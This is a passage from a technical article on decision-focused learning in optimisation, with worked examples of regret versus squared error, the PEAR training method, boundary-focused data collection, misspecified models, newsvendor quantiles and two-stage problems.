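and the entries may be negative. If the true costs are $c = (0, 0)$, the best decision is $(0.5, 0.5)$, at a cost of 0.25.

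The prediction $(3, 3)$ has a squared error of 18. The entries of $z$ always sum to 1, so this prediction adds 3 to the predicted cost of every allowed decision. The planner therefore still chooses $(0.5, 0.5)$ and has no regret. The prediction $(1, -1)$ has a squared error of only 2, but it leads the planner to choose $(-0.5, 1.5)$. That decision's true cost is 1.25, so the regret is 1.

The difference follows from the theorem of Lee and colleagues that, while the same constraints bind, the gradient of regret is the prediction error $e = \hat{c} - c$ multiplied by a matrix $P$. Written out, the matrix is

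$$P = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top (J H^{-1} J^\top)^{-1} J H^{-1}.$$

The matrix $H$ is the curvature of the known cost term, and each row of $J$ is a binding constraint. In the example, $H$ is the identity matrix and $J = (1, 1)$, so

$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Under the constraint, the planner can raise one entry only by lowering the other, so the decision can move only along $(1, -1)$. The matrix $P$ keeps the part of the error in that direction and removes the rest, so $P(3, 3) = (0, 0)$ and $P(1, -1) = (1, -1)$. When the known cost term is quadratic, regret is $\tfrac{1}{2}\,e \cdot Pe$, which is 0 for the error $(3, 3)$ and 1 for $(1, -1)$, as found above.

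In the proof, differentiating the conditions for an optimal decision shows that a small change $d\hat{c}$ in the prediction moves the decision by $-P\,d\hat{c}$. Because the decision is optimal under the prediction, the slope of the predicted cost with respect to the decision is $-J^\top y$, where $y$ holds the multipliers of the binding constraints. The slope of the true cost differs from this by the prediction error, so it is $-e - J^\top y$. Multiplying by $-P$ gives the slope of the true cost with respect to the prediction, $Pe + PJ^\top y$, which reduces to $Pe$ because $P$ removes every direction that the constraints block.

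Curvature determines how far a prediction error moves the decision. If the quadratic term in the example is ten times larger, the error $(1, -1)$ moves the decision a tenth as far, and the regret is 0.1 instead of 1. Additional constraints can also limit the regret. If neither entry of the decision may be negative, the prediction $(1, -1)$ leads to the decision $(0, 1)$ and a regret of 0.25. The constraints then leave no direction free, so $P$ is zero, and a larger error in the same direction adds no regret.

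A linear problem has no curvature, but adding a small term $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|z\|^2$ gives it some. Ziliaskopoulos and colleagues prove that as $\lambda$ goes to zero, the average of $h \cdot Ph$ over all cases approaches the sum over boundaries in their formula. Near a boundary, the smoothed decision moves gradually from one corner of the feasible set to the next instead of jumping. The strip of cost vectors where this happens has a width proportional to $\lambda$, and $P$ is proportional to $1/\lambda$ inside it, so the total effect neither vanishes nor grows as $\lambda$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 1/512$, the average and the sum differed by at most 0.016% for the triangle, the pentagon and the cube.

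### Training on the projected error

The gradient of squared error is the error $e$, apart from a factor of 2. Lee and colleagues therefore propose training predictors with $Pe$ instead, a method they call PEAR (Projected Error As Regret-gradient). For each training case, PEAR solves the optimisation problem under the current prediction, identifies which constraints are binding, and finds $Pe$ by solving a small system of linear equations. For linear problems, they add the small quadratic term and mix a little of the removed error back in, because the projected error can vanish when the decision is at a corner.

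They tested the method on choosing items from a list of 100 under a weight limit. The item values are a polynomial function of the features, but the predictor is linear, so it fits worse as the polynomial's degree rises. Regret in the table is a percentage of the best attainable value, averaged over five runs.

| Degree | Regret, squared-error training | Regret, PEAR | MSE, squared-error training | MSE, PEAR |
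|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.35% | 0.29% | 0.18 | 2.54 |
| 4 | 0.92% | 0.32% | 2.67 | 12.95 |
| 6 | 1.72% | 0.39% | 22.58 | 43.34 |
| 8 | 2.29% | 0.44% | 139.42 | 187.62 |

At degree 4, PEAR had almost five times the MSE and about a third of the regret. PEAR also had lower regret than SPO+, whose regret reached 0.76% at degree 8. But SPO+ training hit the ten-minute time limit in this task, so stopping early may explain some of its disadvantage.

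In the grid task, PEAR had 4.2% regret at degree 8, about the same as SPO+, and its MSE was only 14% higher than with squared-error training. In a portfolio problem with shares from the S&P 100 index, PEAR reduced regret from 90.8% to 85.4%, but its result varied by about 7 percentage points between runs, more than the improvement.

As with SPO+, changing the constraints can undo PEAR's gain, because an error that the projection removes as irrelevant may start to matter. On routes between the other two corners of the grid, PEAR's regret rose to 21.4%, worse than squared-error training but about half the regret of SPO+. But on the item-selection task, PEAR still had lower regret than squared-error training, at 1.6% against 4.3%, after Lee and colleagues cut the weight limit from 50% to 30% of the total weight.

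The theorem is also local. It describes how regret changes only while the set of binding constraints stays the same. Lee and colleagues found that small changes in the predictions altered the status of only 0.30% of the constraints in the grid task and 0.14% in the item-selection task, but they expect less stable gradients in problems where many constraints are close to binding.

### Which data to collect

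If errors matter mostly near boundaries, the data that would correct them are most useful there too. A label is an observation of the true cost vector for one case, and obtaining it may take a survey, a medical test or an engineering study. Statisticians usually label the cases where the prediction is most uncertain. They can instead choose data by its value to a decision, an approach that *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) traces to work by Morris DeGroot in 1962 and Dennis Lindley in 1972.

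Liu gives an example with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature $x$ between 0 and 8, such as the weather. The routes cost the same at about $x = 1$. Collecting labels where $x$ is above 4 improves the predictions, but the better route is already obvious there, so Liu advises collecting labels between 0 and 2.

The size of the benefit depends on the model. Suppose the cost really is a straight line in $x$, and an analyst fits a line to $n$ labels with noise variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the fitted cost at the tie is

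$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{(1 - \bar{x})^2}{s^2}\right),$$

where $\bar{x}$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the labelled values of $x$. Labels spread evenly from 0 to 8 give about $2.7\,\sigma^2/n$, and labels spread evenly from 0 to 2 give $\sigma^2/n$. By the quadratic law, sampling the whole range therefore leaves about 2.7 times as much excess regret for the same number of labels. For a perfectly straight line, labels far from the tie would do just as well if they were balanced on either side of it. Labels close to the tie have the advantage of remaining informative if the true relationship curves.

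*Active Learning For Contextual Linear Optimization* turns the idea into an algorithm. The analyst labels an initial set of cases and fits a predictor, then labels a new case only if its predicted cost vector is within a set distance of a boundary. The cases arrive in batches that double in size. After each batch, the analyst refits the predictor and, from the second batch on, shortens the distance.

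In simulations with predictors trained on SPO+, the study compared this rule with labelling the same number of cases at random:

| Problem | Labels | Regret with random labels, relative to selected labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3-by-3 grid | 5,000 | 108 times |
| 5-by-5 grid | 5,000 | 1.66 times |
| Pricing three products | about 1,050 | 9.1 times |

The simulated data help explain the spread. In the 3-by-3 grid, 97% of cases came from groups with easy decisions, so random labelling used most of its labels on cases where the choice was clear. In the 5-by-5 grid, the figure was 85%. The two simulations also differed in other ways, so this may not be the whole explanation.

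Selecting labels near boundaries did not always help. When the researchers trained the pricing predictor on squared error instead of SPO+, the ratio was 0.80, with an interval from 0.46 to 1.51, so the test did not show that either way of choosing labels was better. The pricing model was linear, while demand was exponential. In the two grid problems, where the model class contained the true relationship, selecting labels helped under squared error too, with ratios of 5.2 and 1.65.

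Sometimes the analyst can choose what to measure within a single decision. For the city planning a subway line, Bennouna and colleagues show that the relevant directions are the differences between decisions that could each be best under some plausible costs. If only two routes could be cheapest, the city needs to know only the difference between their total costs, so it can skip studying any stretch the routes share. Finding the smallest sufficient set of studies is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast on every large problem. The city also has to choose all its studies in advance, because each takes months. When measurements can be made one at a time, *Learning Decision-Sufficient Representations for Linear Optimization* (2026) describes a rule that uses each result to pick the next boundary to check and is guaranteed to find the best decision after a limited number of measurements.

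Measuring the distance to a boundary requires solving or analysing the optimisation problem for every case that might be labelled. *Decision-Focused Sequential Experimental Design* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for linear problems that needs less computation. It keeps a set of candidate predictors and favours cases where their predicted cost vectors differ in direction, regardless of length. Suppose two candidates predict $(1, 2)$ and $(10, 20)$ for one case, and $(10, 11)$ and $(11, 10)$ for another. The first two predictions are about 20 units apart but lead to the same option, while the second two are only about 1.4 units apart and lead to different options, so the rule favours labelling the second case. The rule is approximate because a difference in direction doesn't always affect the choice. If every route crosses the same bridge, for example, a disagreement about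 the crossing time changes the direction of the cost vector but not which route is best.

Wan and colleagues tested the rule on heart-disease records, in a task where missing the disease counted three times as much as a false alarm. Choosing cases by direction lowered regret moderately. Discarding candidate predictors by their regret instead of their squared error made a larger difference.

They also tested it on assigning five text-processing tasks to four language models, when the strongest model could take only one task. Human raters had scored the models' output on 50 texts. The methods that used squared error to choose cases and predictors predicted the scores well, but did not end up with a predictor that gave the best assignment. With so few texts and only five candidate predictors, the experiment is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does.

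## Models too simple to fit well everywhere

Better data help only if the model can use them. In the pricing test, the model class was misspecified, so no number of labels could have made the linear model accurate at every price.

When a model is misspecified, the analyst can only choose where its errors fall. A straight line has two coefficients, so it can match a curve such as $x^2$ at no more than two points and must be wrong everywhere else. Least squares determines where the errors fall by minimising the average squared error over all cases, a criterion that does not depend on the point at which the best decision changes.

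### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a feature $X$, such as wind strength, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A safe route always costs 0.25, and a risky route costs $X^2$. The risky route is cheaper when $X$ is below 1/2. A planner knows the cost of the safe route and predicts the cost of the risky one with a straight line.

The slope of the least-squares line is the covariance of $X$ and $X^2$ divided by the variance of $X$. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line also passes through the averages of $X$ and $X^2$, which are 1/2 and 1/3, so its equation is $x - 1/6$. Its MSE is the variance of $X^2$ minus the part that the line explains:

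$$\frac{4}{45} - \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{180}.$$

The predicted cost reaches 0.25 at $x = 5/12$, so the planner switches to the safe route too early. Between 5/12 and 1/2, each trip costs $1/4 - x^2$ more than it needs to, and the average regret is

$$\int_{5/12}^{1/2} \left(\tfrac{1}{4} - x^2\right) dx = \frac{17}{5184} \approx 0.0033.$$

Lowering the line by 1/12 gives $x - 1/4$, which reaches 0.25 at exactly $x = 1/2$. The lowered line's MSE is $1/180 + 1/144 = 1/80$, which is 2.25 times the original line's, but its regret is zero.

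| Line | MSE | Switches routes at | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x - 1/6$ (least squares) | 0.0056 | 0.417 | 0.0033 |
| $x - 1/4$ | 0.0125 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $100x - 49.75$ | 817 | 0.5 | 0 |

Every rising line through the point $(1/2, 1/4)$ has zero regret. If its slope is $b$, its MSE is $1/80 + (1-b)^2/12$, so $x - 1/4$ is the most accurate of them. A straight line with zero regret therefore has at least 2.25 times the lowest MSE a straight line can achieve.

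The least-squares line is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. Its error in the middle is largest at $x = 1/2$, which happens to be where the routes tie, and is 1/12 there. Applied to that error alone, the quadratic law for small errors gives a regret of about $\tfrac{1}{2}(1/12)^2 \approx 0.0035$, close to the true figure.

If the safe route cost 0.622 instead, the same line would have no regret, because it crosses the curve $x^2$ at that height. So misspecification is not always harmful. *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) proves a related result for planners who fit a probability distribution by maximum likelihood. If the truth differs slightly from the model in a direction that the model's parameters can imitate, the difference has a negligible effect on the decision, whatever the optimisation problem.

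Cases with obvious answers can also move the switching point. If $X$ ranged from 0 to 4, the added cases would all have $X$ above 1, where the safe route is clearly better. But they would change the least-squares line to $4x - 8/3$, and the planner would now switch too late, at about 0.73.

The misplacement is larger in Liu's example, where one route has a fixed cost and the other an uncertain one, and the two cost the same when the feature is about 1. The least-squares line puts the point where they cost the same at 4, while a line that fits much worse puts it in the right place.

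### Two lines and one crossing

In Elmachtoub and Grigas's two-road example, both costs are unknown, and the least-squares lines fit the data closely but cross in the wrong place. Where they cross depends on the difference between the lines, so when they meet at a shallow angle, small errors in each are enough to move the crossing a long way.

Elmachtoub and Grigas found their badly fitting lines by minimising regret, but many other pairs of lines also have zero regret on the 20 data points. The lines only need to cross at a feature value between 0.8 and 0.9, with the correct road's line lower on each side.

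That freedom is also a weakness, because the 20 points don't determine where in the interval the true crossing lies. A driver who relies on a pair with zero training regret can still take the wrong road on a new day. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest minimising a weighted combination of regret and squared error, which would at least rule out the strangest lines.

A least-squares line can even do worse than choosing at random. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a planner picks one of 50 resources by its predicted value. The true value is $10x^3 - 6.5x$, and the model is a straight line. If $x$ is uniform between −1 and 1, the least-squares slope is −0.5, so the planner picks the resource with the lowest $x$. The true value near $x = -1$ is about −3.5, the lowest in that range. Any rising line would lead the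 planner to a resource near $x = 1$, where the true value is highest, at about 3.5. Even a line through the origin with a slope of 0.01 would do this, and its MSE is only 4% higher than the least-squares line's.

On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the model trained on squared error scored −0.95. When Shah, Wilder and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Leaving the Nest*, it scored −0.50, while the best methods reached 0.96.

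Other losses can fail in the same way. In a harder version of the test, a line trained with SPO+ scored −0.68, although a score of 0.69 was possible. *Addressing misspecification in contextual optimization* (2024) gives a small example in which squared error and SPO+ loss are both lower for the prediction that leads to the worse decision.

### Other ways a model can be too simple

Omitting a feature can make a relationship too complicated for the model. Suppose the risky route's cost is $x + z$, where $z$ is a traffic adjustment whose average is $x^2 - x$ when the wind is $x$. A linear model that uses both features is exactly right. If the planner doesn't observe $z$, the best prediction is the average cost given $x$ alone, which is $x^2$, so a linear model is misspecified again. Omitting $z$ also raises the regret that no model can avoid, because the planner cannot respond to changes in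 traffic.

Heavy regularisation has a similar effect. Analysts often penalise large coefficients to stop a model from fitting noise. In the wind example, a penalty of 1/12 times the squared slope halves the slope, and the fitted line becomes $x/2 + 1/12$. The planner now switches routes at $x = 1/3$, and the average regret rises to 1/81, nearly four times that of the least-squares line. The penalty moves every prediction towards the average cost, so it would not have increased the regret if the safe route's cost had equalled that average.

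A decision tree has a budget of splits. It divides cases into groups by a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and it predicts one cost vector for each group. Elmachtoub, Liang and McNellis (2020), in *Decision Trees for Decision-Making under the Predict-then-Optimize Framework*, generated 10,000 cases without noise for two roads with costs

$$c_1 = 5x + 1.9, \qquad c_2 = (5x + 0.4)^2,$$

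where $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The second road is cheaper until about $x = 0.28$. A tree with one split, trained on squared error, splits at 0.62, because the second road's cost varies most at high $x$. The average cost of the second road is higher in both groups, so the driver always takes the first road and is wrong for 28% of feature values. A tree trained on regret splits at 0.28 and makes no mistakes. The squared-error tree needs a depth of four, or up to 16 groups, to come close.

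### Choosing a model by validation error

Most analysts fit several models and keep the one that predicts best on data they held back. In *Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) criticise this routine because each method is judged on a single training sample. They argue that analysts should consider how a method performs over all the samples it might have been trained on, and over populations that may differ from the one the data came from.

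When the candidate models are misspecified, an analyst who selects by MSE can choose the wrong one even if MSE is measured perfectly. An analyst who compares $x - 1/6$ with $x - 1/4$ on validation MSE will choose the first, and a larger validation set only makes that choice more certain. The same can happen when an analyst uses validation MSE to choose the penalty strength, tree depth or features.

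The analyst could instead compare regret on the validation set, much as Wan and colleagues did when they used regret to discard candidate predictors. The analyst would only need to solve the optimisation problem for each prediction, with no new training method.

But validation regret is a noisier guide when few cases are close to a tie. The two lines in the wind example lead to different routes only when $X$ is between 5/12 and 1/2, which is one case in twelve. With 20 validation cases, there is an 18% chance that none falls in that range, in which case the two lines have equal validation regret.

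Selecting by MSE often works well enough. In *PyEPO*, Tang and Khalil (2022) gave an automated tool ten minutes to search five types of model and tune them for low MSE. The selected models usually had lower regret than linear regression or a random forest (an average of many trees) with default settings. They did less well on a 20-stop touring problem, which required 190 predictions at once, and when costs were strongly nonlinear they did worse than linear models trained with SPO+. Tang and Khalil did not also select from the same set of models by regret, so the experiment does not show how much of the shortfall came from selecting by MSE.

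### Does a more flexible model solve the problem?

One could object that the fault in all these examples lies in the model, not in squared error. In the wind example, adding an $x^2$ term to the line makes the prediction exact, so both MSE and regret fall to zero.

The objection is right about the end point, but regret need not fall at every step on the way. Suppose the planner divides the range of $X$ into equal intervals and predicts the average cost in each:

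| Intervals | MSE | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0889 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0264 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.0121 | 0.0123 |
| 4 | 0.0069 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.0044 | 0.0047 |
| 9 | 0.0014 | 0.0015 |

MSE falls with every added interval. Regret is zero when the number of intervals is even, because two intervals then meet at the tie. When the number is odd, the middle interval contains the tie, and the planner takes the safe route throughout it. Going from two intervals to three therefore cuts MSE by more than half but raises regret above zero.

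The regret for odd numbers still shrinks as the intervals get narrower. In this example, a wrong choice requires a prediction error at least as large as the cost difference between the routes. If a model is nearly right everywhere, any wrong route chosen from its predictions therefore costs only slightly more than the best one.

Several experiments support the objection. Lawless and Zhou (2022), in *A Note on Task-Aware Loss via Reweighing Prediction Loss by Decision-Regret*, first fitted a linear model by least squares, then refitted it with more weight on the cases where its decisions had been costly. This cut regret by 30–60% for the more misspecified models, even with large training sets. But a random forest trained on ordinary squared error generally did better than the reweighted linear model.

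Elmachtoub and colleagues found the same pattern on a grid of 24 road segments. With 10,000 training cases, trees trained on squared error did as well as trees trained on regret once their depth reached six, and sometimes slightly better. In a test on real news clicks, a depth-two tree trained on regret had a click probability 4.3% higher than a squared-error tree of the same depth, but less than 0.2% higher than squared-error trees of depth six or more.

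The gap also disappeared when Tang and Khalil used a neural network to predict travel costs from images of video-game maps. Training on squared error led to routes about as good as those from training with SPO+.

### What remains with finite data

Flexible models need more data because they have more coefficients or groups to estimate. Suppose each observed cost of the risky route has noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A line fitted to $n$ observations has a systematic error of 1/12 at the tie, plus a random error with a variance of about $0.25/n$. A curve with an $x^2$ term has no systematic error there, but its random error has a variance of about $0.56/n$.

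By the quadratic law, excess regret is roughly half the expected squared error at the tie, so with fewer than about 45 observations the line leads to better decisions on average than the curve, even though the line is the wrong model. With more observations, the curve does better. At 1,000 observations, the line's excess regret is still about 0.0036, while the curve's is about 0.0003. Nearly all of the line's remaining excess regret comes from misspecification, which more data will not remove.

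The grid tests with trees show the same limit. Elmachtoub and colleagues required at least 20 training cases in every group to keep the averages reliable. With 200 cases, a tree can have at most ten groups, and the squared-error trees could not grow beyond a depth of four. Trees trained on regret had 23–27% less extra travel time than squared-error trees, and those with a single split often beat squared-error trees with no set depth limit. Forests trained on regret had about 20% less extra travel time than forests trained on squared error, so averaging many trees did not remove the difference.

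Some planners also want a simple model because people have to understand or check it. In the tests with 10,000 cases, the deep squared-error trees needed more than twice as many groups as the regret-trained trees to reach similar decisions. A hospital that wants a rule short enough to print on a card cannot use extra splits to make up for training on squared error.

Training on decisions is not always better for a misspecified model, however. *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization* (2025) compares it with maximum likelihood for problems with nonlinear costs. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues prove that training on decisions makes large regrets less likely when the model is badly wrong, but that maximum likelihood can do better when the model is only slightly wrong. A small systematic error can matter less than the extra noise from fitting a model to decisions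 alone.

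## Problems where the average outcome is the wrong thing to predict

In the examples so far, total cost was linear in the unknown costs, so a planner who knew the exact conditional mean would have made the best decisions the features allow. Without linearity, a predictor can output the exact conditional mean, and so have the lowest possible MSE, and still lead to bad decisions. More data or a more flexible model would not help, because training with squared error could at best produce the same conditional mean.

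The standard example is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing how much customers will want. Suppose demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, a missed sale costs the seller 9, and an unsold unit costs 1. If the seller orders $q$ units, the average number left unsold is $q^2/200$ and the average number of missed sales is $(100-q)^2/200$. The expected cost is

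$$C(q) = \frac{q^2}{200} + \frac{9\,(100-q)^2}{200}.$$

Ordering the mean, 50 units, costs $12.5 + 112.5 = 125$, while ordering 90 units costs $40.5 + 4.5 = 45$. But 90 is a much worse forecast of demand, with an expected squared error of about $833 + 40^2 = 2{,}433$, compared with 833 for the mean.

A seller who knew each day's demand would order exactly that amount and have no cost, so these expected costs are also average regrets. No order brings the average regret below 45, so ordering the mean has an excess regret of 80.

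### Average cost and the cost of an average day

A seller who treats mean demand as certain chooses the order that would be best if demand were always 50. The table compares the cost when demand is 50 with the true expected cost.

| Order | Cost if demand is 50 | Expected cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 125 | 125 |
| 75 | 25 | 56.25 | 31.25 |
| 90 | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

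The expected cost is never lower than the cost at expected demand. This is a case of Jensen's inequality: the average of a convex function is at least as high as the function at the average. For a fixed order $q$, the cost $\phi(q, D)$ is a V-shaped function of demand $D$, so it is convex and

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(q, D)] \ge \phi(q, \mathbb{E}[D]).$$

The difference does harm here because it varies with the size of the order. It is zero for an order of 100, because demand never exceeds 100, so the cost is a straight line over the whole range of demand. It is largest for an order of 50, the order that looks best when demand is average.

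If the cost were $(q - D)^2$, the difference between the expected cost and the cost at the mean would be 833 for every order, so the mean would still be the best order. Planning on the mean can therefore work even when the cost is nonlinear. Schutte, Veviurko and colleagues (2025) prove in *Sufficient Decision Proxies for Decision-Focused Learning* that planning on the mean is worse than the best decision whenever the expected cost and the cost at the mean have different minimisers.

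Liu gives a more extreme example of the problem, in which an investor weighs expected return against variance. If the investor replaces the uncertain returns with a forecast, every portfolio has zero variance, so the investor ignores risk and buys whatever has the highest predicted return. The risk penalties in earlier sections avoided this because they were known in advance and did not depend on the forecast.

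### The best order is a quantile

Suppose the seller has ordered $q$ units and is considering one more. The extra unit saves 9 if demand exceeds $q$ and costs 1 if it does not. Let $F(q)$ be the probability that demand is at most $q$. The extra unit is worth ordering as long as

$$9\,(1 - F(q)) > F(q),$$

which means as long as $F(q)$ is below 0.9. The best order is therefore the 90% quantile, the level that demand stays within 90% of the time. If a missed sale costs $u$ and an unsold unit costs $o$, the same argument gives

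$$F(q^*) = \frac{u}{u + o}.$$

*Decision-Focused Bias Correction for Fluid Approximation* (Er and Liu, 2025) shows that a seller who pays $c$ for each unit ordered and loses $p$ on each missed sale should order the $1 - c/p$ quantile of demand. With $c = 1$ and $p = 10$, this is the same problem as before, because a missed sale loses 10 but saves the purchase price of 1.

If a missed sale costs as much as an unsold unit, the best order is the median of demand. If demand is also symmetric, the median equals the mean, so the mean is also the best order. The mean is the wrong order when the costs are unequal or demand is skewed, unless the two effects cancel.

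A seller can predict the mean and add a fixed safety margin, such as 40 units, which works if demand has the same spread every day. Suppose instead that Monday's demand is spread evenly from 40 to 60 units and Saturday's from 0 to 100. The conditional mean is 50 on both days, but the best orders are 58 and 90, with an average cost of 27. A seller who works only from the mean forecast has to order the same amount on both days. The best such order is 80 units, with an average cost of 40.

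The features distinguish Mondays from Saturdays, but a forecast of the mean discards the difference. Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) point out in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that nonlinear problems such as this one require more than the conditional mean, and usually the whole conditional distribution.

### Which forecast each loss favours

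The seller could also train the predictor on a different loss. Statisticians call a statistic, such as the mean or the median, elicitable if there is a loss for which it is always the unique best forecast. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* collects the results on which losses elicit which statistics.

Squared error elicits the mean. Absolute error elicits the median, for the same reason that the median is the best order when the two costs are equal. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the error for outcomes above it and increases the error for outcomes below it, so the best forecast has half the probability on each side. To elicit another quantile, the loss has to weight the two sides differently. Pinball loss does this. For a forecast $x$, an outcome $y$ and a quantile level $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, it is

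$$L_\alpha(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha\,(y - x) & \text{if } y \ge x, \\ (1 - \alpha)(x - y) & \text{if } y < x. \end{cases}$$

At $\alpha = 0.9$, each unit of underestimation adds 0.9 to the pinball loss and each unit of overestimation adds 0.1. The seller's cost is ten times this loss, so training on the loss is the same as training on the cost of the orders.

The choice of loss can move the best forecast a long way when demand is skewed. Suppose demand is 10, 20, 30, 40 or 150, each equally often, and the seller has the same costs as before:

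| Loss | Best forecast | Average cost if the seller orders it |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 50 (mean) | 200 |
| Absolute error | 30 (median) | 240 |
| Absolute percentage error | 20 | 290 |
| Pinball loss at 90% | 150 (90% quantile) | 100 |

Absolute percentage error divides the size of the error by the outcome. Gneiting shows that the best forecast under this measure is the median after weighting each outcome by one over its size, which favours low forecasts. That would make it a particularly bad choice for a seller who loses more from missed sales than from leftover stock. In three surveys of businesses that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of respondents used this measure.

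A mismatch between the forecast and the loss can also make a well-informed forecaster score worse than an uninformed one. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process that generated the values and always reported the conditional mean, while a "pessimist" always reported 0.05. The informed forecaster had the lower squared error, 5.07 against 7.61. But its absolute error was slightly higher, 0.97 against 0.96, and its absolute percentage error was about 18 times as high. When the informed forecaster reported the median instead, its absolute error fell to 0.86.

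Some statistics are not elicitable, meaning that no loss function has an expected value that is minimized only by the correct prediction. If two distributions share the same value of an elicitable statistic, any mixture of them must share it too. Variance fails this test. An outcome that is always 0 and one that is always 10 both have zero variance, but an equal mixture of the two has a variance of 25. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) also lists the mode and expected shortfall (the average loss in the worst cases) as not elicitable. An analyst can still estimate the variance by training one predictor for the average outcome and another for the average squared outcome, which are both elicitable, and subtracting the square of the first prediction from the second.

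### Uncertain limits and later adjustments

The newsvendor problem can look linear if the uncertainty is in a constraint instead of the cost. The seller pays a fixed price per unit ordered and a fixed penalty per missed sale, but cannot sell more than customers want. The decision then has two stages. The seller first orders stock, then observes demand and sells as much as both allow. Liu compares four kinds of two-stage problem that differ in where the uncertainty enters.

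| What is uncertain | Example | Does a forecast of the mean suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first decision | Price of fuel ordered now and billed later | Yes |
| Limit on the first decision | Load that a river is deep enough to carry | No |
| Cost of the later adjustment | Travel time on a road chosen at a junction | No |
| Limit on the later adjustment | Demand that limits how much stock a seller can sell | No |

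The fuel bill is linear in the price, and the buyer cannot change the order later, so only the average price matters.

Suppose a river barge can carry 80 tonnes when the water is low and 120 when it is high, each half the time. The average limit is 100 tonnes, but a barge carrying 100 tonnes runs aground on half its trips. An operator who needs every trip to succeed has to plan on 80. If the limit varied continuously and the operator could accept failure on 10% of trips, the right load would be the 10% quantile of the limit.

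Planning on the mean undervalues flexibility when the planner can respond to the costs later. Suppose a driver can take the motorway, which takes 10 minutes, or spend 1 minute going to a junction, see the traffic, and then choose between the motorway, which still takes 10 minutes from there, and a back road that takes either 5 or 17 minutes, equally often. The back road averages 11 minutes, so a driver who plans on the mean expects to choose the motorway at the junction and therefore doesn't go there. But a driver at the junction can take the back road when it takes 5 minutes and the motorway otherwise, which averages $1 + (5 + 10)/2 = 8.5$ minutes. A forecast of 11 minutes for the back road has the lowest expected squared error, but any forecast below 9 would have led the driver to the junction, which is the better decision.

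When the limit on the later adjustment is uncertain, the effect is the opposite, and planning for the mean underestimates the cost. A seller who expects demand of 50 units and orders 50 plans for no missed sales, but can miss 12.5 on average.

Duality does not remove this difficulty. Every linear program has a dual problem in which the limits become cost coefficients, so uncertain limits turn into uncertain costs. Liu explains that the mean is still not enough, because the best dual variables depend on the outcome, just as the driver's choice at the junction depends on the traffic the driver has seen.

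### When no single forecast works

A 90% quantile and an 8-minute forecast for the back road are poor estimates of the average, but each is a single number that leads to the best decision. *Forecasting Outside the Box* (Homem-de-Mello, Valencia and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a forecast exists for a broad class of two-stage linear problems in which the cost and effect of each later adjustment are known. The forecast may be a value that could never occur. Schutte and colleagues point out that the proof requires every limit in the second stage to be uncertain. If some limits are fixed, there may be no such forecast.

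Another example has a single unknown number, the return on shares. Each year an investor divides savings between a bank account that pays 5% and shares whose return is equally likely to be anything from −100% to 170%. To get the highest long-run growth, the investor aims to maximise the average logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

The mean return on the shares is 35%. An investor who treats that return as certain buys only shares, and the savings shrink by about 0.7% a year in the long run. Under the best plan, the investor keeps about 46.5% in the bank, and the savings grow by about 13% a year. No single forecast of the share return leads to that plan, because splitting the money helps only when the return is uncertain. If the forecast is above 5%, the investor buys only shares, and if it is below 5%, the investor keeps everything in the bank. At exactly 5%, every split earns the same,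 so the forecast gives no reason to choose the best one.

Er and Liu show that the same thing can happen when a manager buys capacity to serve several types of customer. Their example has two types of customer and three resources. Each type has a dedicated resource that can serve only that type, and one unit of each dedicated resource costs 9 in total. The third resource is flexible, so it can serve either type, and it costs 6 per unit, more than either dedicated resource. Demand is either three customers of the first type or three of the second, with equal probability. Turning a customer away costs 30 or 32, depending on the type.

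| Plan | Purchase cost | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan on the mean, 1.5 customers of each type | 13.5 | 46.5 | 60 |
| Plan on three customers of each type | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| Buy three flexible units | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The flexible units are best because the manager doesn't know which customers will come. When the manager plans from a single forecast, he treats it as certain, and a dedicated resource is cheaper for every customer in it, so no forecast can lead him to buy the flexible units. The lowest cost a single forecast can achieve is 27, by predicting six customers when only three ever come.

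Er and Liu also work out when a network of customers and resources avoids this problem. A sufficient forecast exists for every distribution of demand if and only if each resource that an optimal plan might include is the cheapest way to serve at least one type of customer, and serving that customer with it costs no more than the penalty for turning them away. The flexible resource in the example fails this condition. When the condition fails, a sufficient forecast may still exist for some distributions, depending on which resources the best plan includes.

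Forecasting each period separately can help. If three customers of the first type always came in the morning and three of the second type in the afternoon, separate forecasts for each half of the day would lead the manager to buy flexible units and use them twice, while a forecast of the daily average would not.

Er and Liu used hourly forecasts of this kind in a simulated emergency department with six patient types and seven staff pools. They based four of the arrival patterns on records from a hospital in Iowa and made up the other two. They calculated which hourly figures would have led to the best staffing in the past and extrapolated those instead of predicting mean arrivals. For three patient types, the resulting forecast was flat all day, although real arrivals rose and fell.

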